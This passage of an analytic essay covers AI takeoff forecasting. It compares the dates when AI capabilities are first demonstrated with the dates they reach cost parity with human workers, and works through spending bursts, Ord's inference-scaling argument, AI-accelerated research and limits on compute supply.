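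Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what to measure. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the amount of computing needed for a given task falls, which is close to tracking the price of a fixed capability. Yudkowsky said this would be interesting but was not obviously relevant to anything important. The date of first demonstration matters more for his concern.

### How each date can mislead

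Comparing the best skill at any price with the best skill at the human price gives four possible patterns:

| Best skill at any price | Best skill at the human price | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps | Rises smoothly | Somebody spent far more than usual |
| Jumps | Jumps | A new method, cheap from the start |
| Rises smoothly | Jumps | A price cut or a much cheaper model |
| Rises smoothly | Rises smoothly | No jump, though use may still change suddenly at parity |

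#### A burst of spending

Suppose the price of any fixed skill falls by a factor of d each year and laboratories normally spend the same amount per task on record attempts. If one laboratory spends k times as much, it reaches a given skill

log(k)/log(d) years

earlier than the trend would predict. At a tenfold yearly fall, spending 1,000 times as much brings the first demonstration forward by three years. At a threefold fall, it brings it forward by 6.3 years. The cost-parity date does not move.

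On ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview's record run used about 172 times as much computing as its cheaper run. If costs fell tenfold each year, it would take about 2.2 years to offset that difference.

AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend, so a jump of 2.2 or even three years does not qualify. If costs fall tenfold each year, a laboratory would have to spend ten billion times as much as usual to get ten years ahead. The ten-year standard comes from trends that often moved slowly, so it can exclude jumps that matter in AI. If AI takes six years to cross the human skill range, a record that comes three years early skips half of that period.

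Several of AI Impacts' large jumps look like bursts of spending or effort on something few people needed. The *Great Eastern* never had a full hold and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell about 25 miles into the air, more than 200 years ahead of the trend in altitude. But it carried a small payload, was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city, and was meant to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anybody thought it worth building.

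Progress after a record helps to identify a burst of spending. If the laboratory returns to its usual spending, it should set no new record until ordinary progress catches up, which takes the same log(k)/log(d) years. Apparently, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. After the superconductor discovery of 1987, by contrast, the record temperature kept rising, at 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4, because researchers had found a new family of materials.

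Money spent on research and factories, as in the Manhattan Project, can make every later unit cheaper, but money spent on extra inference compute buys one result and the next costs just as much. An analyst should therefore record the cost of the run separately from the cost of developing the system.

Faster hardware can have the same effect as a larger budget. AI Impacts found no jump in computer chess ratings between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The most noticeable point, in 2008, was four years ahead of the trend. The Swedish association stopped using its old test PC that year, so better hardware may explain some of the gain.

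#### A smooth fall in price

Cost parity can mislead in the opposite way. If the bookkeeping machine's price falls at a steady rate, it drops from $121 in December 2032 to $100 in January 2033. That fall of about 17% is no faster than in any other month, but it brings the machine to parity at the same time for every firm that pays its bookkeeper $100.

Whether this looks sudden across a whole economy depends on how much cost ratios differ between tasks. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the cost ratios follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. About 68% of tasks then lie within one standard deviation of the median, a range 2σ wide. If every price falls by a factor of d a year, the logarithms all fall by log₁₀(d) a year, and the middle 68% of tasks cross parity in

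2σ/log₁₀(d) years.

With σ = 0.5, the most expensive of these tasks has a cost ratio ten times that of the cheapest, so if cost ratios fall tenfold each year, all the tasks reach parity within one year of each other. With σ = 1.5, the range is a factor of 1,000 and they take three years to reach parity. The table shows the share of tasks at or past parity for both values of σ.

| Time from the median task's parity date | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.5 |
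|---|---|---|
| 2 years before | Under 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 year before | 2% | 25% |
| Same day | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year after | 98% | 75% |
| 2 years after | Over 99.9% | 91% |

Someone counting the tasks that AI can do economically would see an abrupt change in the first column and a gradual one in the second, although prices fall at the same steady rate in both. If prices fall only threefold a year, the middle 68% of tasks reach cost parity over 2.1 years with σ = 0.5 and over 6.3 years with σ = 1.5.

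These standard deviations are invented, and the model leaves out several things that would slow the change, including tasks that AI can't yet do and checking costs that never fall.

The share of tasks at parity can rise faster when prices fall in steps. If a new model cuts every price tenfold in one day, the share can jump from 16% to 84% with σ = 0.5, but with σ = 1.5 the largest possible jump is from 37% to 63%.

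The first non-stop transatlantic flight is an example of a threshold, though of distance instead of price. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed that record ocean liners reached in 1909. Aircraft got steadily faster after that, but none could cross the Atlantic non-stop until one had a range of about 1,600 miles. When two British airmen made the crossing in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing speed therefore jumped, even though aircraft speed had improved gradually over the previous 16 years.

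The ballistic missile repeated the pattern in 1957. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that anyone who had followed rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

An analyst who tracks the cost ratio before it reaches 1 can likewise predict a switch at cost parity. To forecast how sudden the switch will be, the analyst needs cost ratios for a representative sample of tasks, because the median task's parity date is the same whether the middle 68% of tasks reach parity over one year or three.

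## Using the dates in a takeoff forecast

A takeoff forecast needs a measure of how much the world has changed. In 2018 Christiano proposed world output, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. By his definition, which AI Impacts quotes, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output has to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years, several times the rate of recent decades.

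Nick Bostrom uses "slow" differently. In *Superintelligence*, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A takeoff that Christiano counts as slow could be over in five years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

### What world output measures

In January 2031 the hypothetical bookkeeping machine costs $10,000 to produce a set of accounts worth $100. Running it on 1,000 sets would cost $10 million and produce $100,000 worth of work, so the demonstration adds almost nothing to world output. Cost parity in 2033 also adds little at first, because a firm saves nothing by paying $100 a set for the machine instead of a bookkeeper. If the price keeps falling tenfold a year, the firm saves $90 a set by January 2034. A forecast of output growth should therefore start from the cost-parity date or later. The main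 exception is spending on the technology itself, since building a data centre counts towards output before anyone uses it.

Measured output can also understate progress. Suppose people spend half their money on things that AI can make and half on things it cannot. A basket of goods that used to cost $100 costs $55 if AI makes its half ten times cheaper, and just over $50 if AI makes it 10,000 times cheaper. The second AI is a thousand times more cost-effective than the first, but its basket costs only about a tenth less.

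*A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI can fully replace human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles in one year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output. With some growth in human output, world output also doubles over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. The table gives results for other AI growth rates, with human output growing 3% a year.

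| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output, relative to human output, when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in world output over the previous four years | Slow by Christiano's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 194% | 3.1 times | Yes |
| 3 times | 97% | 2.2 times | Yes |
| 4 times | 49% | 1.7 times | No |
| 10 times | 12% | 1.3 times | No |

The dividing line is about 3.2 times a year. AI output here means work somebody would pay for, so it depends on how many copies of a system developers can run and what each copy costs.

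### Ord's argument about price and copies

Toby Ord argues that the price of the first human-level systems depends on how developers build them. He first made the argument in the essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which the research group Forethought published in February 2025, and revised it that October in a technical report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*.

One route is to use more computation in training. Training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, which the developer can then use to run many copies of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated "millions" of copies. Each copy costs little to run, so the first human-level system might cost far less than human labour. Its developer could deploy it at once and spend the large profits on chips to run more copies.

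The other route is to let a model compute for longer on each task. Each tenfold increase in inference compute can make the system up to ten times as expensive to run, so the first human-level system might cost more than hiring a person. Ord suggests that safety researchers could then study it, and policymakers could see demonstrations, before it transformed society.

The same choice affects how many copies can run at once. If each task needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so a developer that could have run a million copies can run 10,000. In his technical report, Ord adds that the developer could instead run all million copies at a hundredth of the speed. Amodei estimates that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so the slowed copies would work at 0.1 to 1 times human speed. The total work done each day is the same either way,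 but the slower copies would be much less useful for an urgent job.

#### Three routes to the same skill

The speed of speech gives a rough idea of how much inference it might take to push the price above a wage. People talk at about 130 words a minute, or around 10,400 tokens an hour. At OpenAI's September 2026 price of $20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, an hour of output at that speed costs 21 cents.

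Suppose human-level skill would take 300 times as much training compute as that model used. Developers who train efficiently divide extra compute about equally between a larger model and more data, so the running cost grows with the square root of training compute, here by a factor of 17. The rule of thumb in Ord's February essay is that ten times as much inference has about the same effect as five times as much training. The table compares the routes with a software engineer who costs $120 an hour.

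| Training compute | Inference compute | Running cost per hour | Cost ratio | Copies on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 times | Unchanged | $3.60 | 0.03 | 1,000,000 |
| 12 times | 100 times | $72 | 0.6 | 50,000 |
| Unchanged | 3,500 times | $720 | 6 | 5,000 |

The 300-fold requirement is a guess, and talking speed is a crude substitute for thinking speed. But on these numbers, only the last route creates a parity lag, which would last nine months if prices fell tenfold a year and 20 months if they fell threefold. That route may be impossible, since Ord notes that the benefits of extra inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

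The middle route uses 100 times as much inference but still runs 5% as many copies as the training route, compared with 1% in Ord's example. Ord assumes that both models cost the same per token. If less training also means a smaller model, each token is cheaper, which offsets part of the drop in the number of copies.

#### An earlier demonstration or a later parity date

Developers can use extra inference to demonstrate a capability earlier, which leaves more time to study it before it reaches cost parity. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. By his rule of thumb, 100 times as much inference compute is worth 25 times as much training compute, or two years of growth at that rate. A developer who pays for that much inference can demonstrate the capability two years early without changing when it reaches cost parity.

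Ord was mainly considering a different case, in which progress from training has stalled. Training then won't produce a cheaper version, so parity comes only when inference itself gets cheaper. A forecaster who expects a long lag should say which case the forecast assumes.

The time for study could also disappear. Developers can use expensive inference during training, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program searched thousands of possible continuations before each move, which made it play better than the model could without searching. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of the search, and repeated the process with the improved model. If this works for general skills, the developer pays for most of the expensive inference once, and can then sell a system that is cheap to run. Ord warns that policymakers might then know less about the most advanced systems,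 so the expensive stage could pass inside a laboratory without outsiders knowing.

First successes so far have been both expensive, as on ARC-AGI-1, and cheap, as on GDPval. By Ord's own figures, AI agents cost at most a few times as much per hour as a human, and in 2026 he called the upward trend in those costs weak evidence. This doesn't refute his conditional argument, but it gives little reason to expect cost parity to lag the first demonstration by many years.

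### AI research before wage parity

Developers may start using AI researchers while these still cost more than human ones. Suppose 200 people need a year to finish a new model that will earn $1 billion a month. Their laboratory can't find more people with the right skills, but it can add 200 AI researchers at $5 million a year each, ten times a human salary. If this shortens the project from 12 months to 10, the AI researchers cost about $830 million and the laboratory earns an extra $2 billion.

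The gain can be larger if the AI works faster than a person. Ten ordinary researchers cannot always replace one who works ten times as fast, because each experiment may depend on the result of the last. A laboratory racing a competitor might pay far more than ten salaries for that speed.

OpenAI's spending fits this account. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices, and the member at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* gives the recent growth rate of this use.

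Ordinary companies are less willing to pay. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped each user's spending. Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks.

OpenAI's figures do not prove that it pays more for agents than it would pay a person for the same work, though. It can run its own models for less than customers pay, and a $7,000 bill may cover several days of work, since the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People also intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

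In Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff, developers can use less compute to train a system if they use more to run it. The first system that can automate research may therefore arrive earlier and cost more to run. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports his main prediction that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and will become significantly superhuman within another year.

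If AI systems speed up AI research while they are still expensive to run, they may also bring down the price of AI for other work. A forecaster who assumes that prices fall at a constant rate would then set the date of cost parity with human bookkeepers too late. The size of this error depends on whether each improvement in AI leads to others about as large.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback loops in AI progress. It measures each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, and multiplies the elasticities around the loop.

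As a simplified example, suppose that a 1% improvement in AI leads to 0.6% more research, and that 1% more research improves AI by 0.5%. The product of 0.6 and 0.5 is 0.3, so an initial 1% improvement leads to a further 0.3%, then 0.09%, and so on, for a total of about 1.4%. If the product were above 1, each round of improvement would be larger than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the real feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger. Laboratories could therefore pay more for AI researchers than for human ones, and get a useful speed-up, without starting an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for the possibility that AI gets better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. In that case, research could accelerate while world output barely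 changed.

### How computing supply limits takeoff

Cost parity matters even to a laboratory that will pay ten times a human salary for one AI researcher, because it may not be able to pay that much for thousands. If the laboratory has a computing budget of $10 billion a year, 1,000 AI researchers at $5 million each would use half of it. At cost parity, or $500,000 each, they would use 5% and leave more computing for everything else.

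Much of the rest goes on experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports indicating that OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 to run them. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading companies considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every employee. They thought compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck even with this 900-fold increase in thinking.

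Their concern is easy to express as a formula. If a fraction e of research time goes on experiments that cannot run faster, and everything else speeds up by a factor of S, research as a whole speeds up by

1/(e + (1 − e)/S).

If S is 900, research is only twice as fast when experiments take up half the time, and five times as fast when they take up a fifth. The formula doesn't include the possibility that better researchers might choose more useful experiments.

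Adding copies may also bring diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an argument by its head of economics, Philip Trammell, that research can be divided among only so many workers before coordinating them and combining their results becomes the problem. In standard growth models, by contrast, doubling the number of virtual researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. If Trammell is right, a laboratory loses less when expensive inference reduces the number of copies than when it makes every copy slower.

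OpenAI's use of computing in August suggests that spare capacity is valuable inside a laboratory. Security restrictions cut the computing available for its Astra-class models by 59.2% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of what was freed. These figures cover only one kind of training work, but they are consistent with OpenAI having more uses for computing than its chips can supply.

#### How many agents the world's chips could run

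*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI estimate of how many AI agents the world could run at once. Epoch AI starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, because shortages of this memory limit how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It then converts the memory into a number of chips and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run.

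Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the chips could run 33 to 171 million agents using leading models. An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, the same as 4.2 full-time employees, so these agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With the cheaper model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

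These are upper limits on hours worked and do not measure the quality of the work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gave an earlier figure of about 7 million for OpenAI alone, but warned that this did not mean 7 million people would lose their jobs, because AI could not do everything they did. Data centres also take time to build, and laboratories need chips for training and experiments.

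Ord's example would greatly reduce these totals. If a future human-level system needed 100 times as much computing per hour as today's leading agents, the same chips could run only 0.33 to 1.7 million copies. Working nonstop, those copies would supply as many hours as 1.4 to 7.2 million employees, or roughly 0.3 to 1.4 million if laboratories used four-fifths of the chips for other purposes. Such a system could reach cost parity and still replace only a small share of workers.

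A shortage can also delay parity for most buyers. Suppose a human-level agent costs $20 an hour to run, but developers can run so few that AI laboratories offer $200 an hour for them. A firm that pays its staff $50 an hour cannot afford the agent at that price, even though running it costs less than half as much as the staff. The laboratories would reach cost parity years before the firm did.

There may instead be too many agents for the available work. Li and Bye calculate that serving paying customers with a fifth of the computing, at current prices, would imply annual revenue of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. If leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices also show no sign of a worsening shortage, since the index ITPro cites fell from over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September.

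#### How quickly supply can grow

Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity to run agents has grown faster. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li attributes the difference to how well newer chips handle this work, which depends on memory as well as raw speed. At those rates, chips alone would take three to four years to make up for a hundredfold increase in computing per task, though more efficient models would shorten that.

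Growth of 4.6 times a year is above the 3.2 threshold between slow and fast takeoff in the simple output model. If AI could already replace people completely and buyers used every agent, takeoff would be too fast to meet Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. Neither condition holds, and the growth may not last. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian press report on the estimate, notes that Epoch expects growth to slow, partly because the next generation of Nvidia chips should bring a smaller improvement. In a test with a real model, one leading chip also delivered only about half the performance Epoch had calculated.

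Money alone cannot quickly remove the limit on chip supply. Epoch AI found that four chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025, by value. A developer who wants more chips quickly mostly has to outbid other buyers, so one laboratory's supply can grow much faster than the world's.

### Writing the forecast

A takeoff forecast should give enough information for readers to see which predictions depend on price. The forecaster can set it out in this order:

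1. Name the skill, the human comparison group and the success rate, and give the first-demonstration date with the cost of an acceptable result.
2. Give the cost-parity date for the same skill and success rate, with the human wage.
3. State the parity lag as a range, with the cost ratio and the rates of price decline behind it. Include "never" if checking costs could prevent parity.
4. Estimate how many copies developers can run at each date, and who can buy access to them.
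5. For each predicted effect, name the date that drives it.

The last step matters most when the lag is long, because the effects can then be years apart.

| Predicted effect | Date to use | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Public alarm and new safety research | First demonstration | Whether outsiders learn of the system and can test it |
| A few very harmful uses | When the price falls to what an attacker would pay | Access, safeguards and the number of attempts needed |
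| Faster AI research | When the price falls to what a laboratory would pay | Chips for experiments and the strength of the feedback loops |
| Replacement of workers | Cost parity, including checking | Number of copies on sale and speed of adoption |
| Faster growth in world output | After cost parity, as the price keeps falling | Millions of copies and a wide range of tasks |

Harmful uses come early because someone who wants help with a weapon may need high performance on only a few tasks, as Ord points out in his technical report. Limiting the number of copies does little to prevent these uses.

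Suppose a laboratory demonstrates an AI researcher in January 2030 at a cost of $5 million a year, when human researchers earn $500,000. The laboratory would pay up to $1.5 million for each AI researcher and has set aside $500 million a year to run them. The forecaster expects the cost to fall between threefold and tenfold a year.

| Yearly cost of an AI researcher | Date | Number the laboratory can run | Likely effect |
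|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | January 2030 | 100 | Safety studies and demonstrations |
| $1.5 million | July 2030 to February 2031 | 333 | AI research begins to speed up |
| $500,000 | January 2031 to February 2032 | 1,000 | AI can replace researchers at normal salaries |
| $50,000 | January 2032 to March 2034 | 10,000 | Large savings, and wide use if other buyers have access |

Research begins to speed up about six to twelve months before wage parity. World output would take longer to respond. Even if all laboratories ran a million of these AI researchers in total, their work would be worth $500 billion a year at human salaries, or half a percent of a $100 trillion world economy. To predict that output will double, a forecaster would also have to argue that AI will take over many other kinds of work, or that its discoveries will make the rest of the economy far more productive.

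If the first system costs $1 million a year instead of $5 million, the laboratory will want to use it immediately. The forecaster should move the start of faster research to January 2030 and cut the parity lag to between four and eight months, but leave the date for safety studies and demonstrations unchanged.
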